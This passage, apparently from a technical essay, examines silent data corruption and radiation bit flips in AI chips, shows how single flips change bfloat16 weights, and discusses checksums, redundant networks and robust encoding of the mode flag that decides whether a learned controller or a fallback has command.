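The regulators could act before establishing the cause because they had identified a plausible way for a catastrophic failure to happen, an older software version had a long record, and going back to it took a few hours. A company that runs a learned controller could do the same only if it had kept an earlier version ready to install. It would also have to check that the old model still worked with any sensors, maps or other software that had changed since.

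### Silent errors in AI chips

Chips that run neural networks also make silent errors, in which they produce wrong results without reporting a fault. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors, and attributed six of them to silent data corruption. That is about one per 400 years of operation for a single chip. At the same rate, a fleet of 3,000 robots with one such chip each would have about seven a year. Meta's count excludes errors that nobody noticed.

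Radiation causes only some of these errors. In 2025 Meta reported silent faults in roughly one in a thousand devices, far more than it would expect from cosmic rays. Many faults come from manufacturing defects or wear. A test can find a defective chip because the chip tends to repeat its mistake, but a chip hit by a neutron will normally pass every later test.

Google has tested one of its AI chips in a proton beam to see whether it could work on a satellite. In results from November 2025, the chip's memory was the most sensitive part, but it began to behave irregularly only after nearly three times the radiation dose expected in five years in orbit. This is encouraging about accumulated damage but is little evidence about single bit flips, which can happen on the first day.

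Error rates at flight altitude give a better idea of how many bit flips a large model might have. A solar storm on 11 November 2025, twelve days after the JetBlue incident, raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its usual level. SIDC cites an estimate of around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak. At that rate, a model with 7 billion two-byte weights, which take up 14 gigabytes, would have about 840 flips an hour. On an ordinary day it might have about 84, if flips are proportional to the radiation dose. AI chips use different memory, so the real numbers could be much higher or lower.

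Error-correcting memory would repair nearly all of these bit flips. Even at 840 flips an hour, the chance that two land in the same 64-bit group within the hour is only about 1 in 5,000. The greater risks are a single particle that flips several neighbouring bits, and flips inside the processor.

### A flipped weight and a flipped mode flag

Most bit flips in a model's weights do little harm, because each output depends on many weights. Some are harmful because of how computers store numbers. The table shows how bit flips change a weight of 0.02 stored in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two) and seven for the remaining digits.

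| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest digit | 0.0201 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 0.01 |
| Sign | −0.02 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | About 7 × 10³⁶ |

The last change can outweigh every other number in the calculation. It is also the easiest to catch, because a program can reject any weight outside the range the weights had when training ended. Weights stored as 8-bit whole numbers avoid such extremes, since flipping one bit changes them by at most half of their range.

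A weight with a flipped bit stays wrong until it is reloaded, so it can affect every later decision, whereas a flip in a temporary value affects only one calculation or a few. Weights should not change while the model is in use, so they are fairly easy to protect. The computer can regularly calculate a checksum, a short number derived from all the weights, and reload the model if the checksum has changed.

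Running two copies of a network and comparing their outputs would also catch most bit flips, but not mistakes the network learned in training. A monitor with a different network could catch some of those mistakes, but two different networks often disagree slightly when neither has failed, so the comparison would need a looser threshold than it would for two copies.

A mode flag, the stored value that determines which channel has command, is a much smaller target. At the ordinary rate assumed above, a given bit flips about once in 150,000 years of flying. But 6,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulate about 2,000 years of flying annually. If each aircraft had 1,000 unprotected bits that could affect which channel has command, one would flip somewhere in the fleet about 13 times a year.

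The consequence depends on where the flag is stored. Suppose that two computers each keep one bit, with 1 meaning "I have command".

| Flag that flips | Result |
|---|---|
| The active computer's own flag, from 1 to 0 | Neither computer has command |
| The standby computer's own flag, from 0 to 1 | Both have command |
| A single flag that both computers read | The wrong computer has command |

The shared flag preserves exclusivity, and if the standby is ready, a flip may cause only an unnecessary switchover. If the standby has old data or unsuitable settings, like the second console at Nogales, the switchover itself can cause an accident. A flip during a recovery can also return command from a verified backup to the learned controller that caused the danger. This can happen without an error in either controller's calculations, so comparing their outputs may not reveal it.

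A designer can make such flips nearly harmless with little overhead by storing the mode as a pattern instead of a single bit, for example 00001111 for the primary channel and 11110000 for the fallback. One flip then produces a pattern that matches neither mode, and the program can restore the nearest valid one. Bringing the pattern closer to the other mode would take at least five flips. The arbiter should also recompute the mode from current conditions in every control cycle, so that a corrupted flag lasts only milliseconds.
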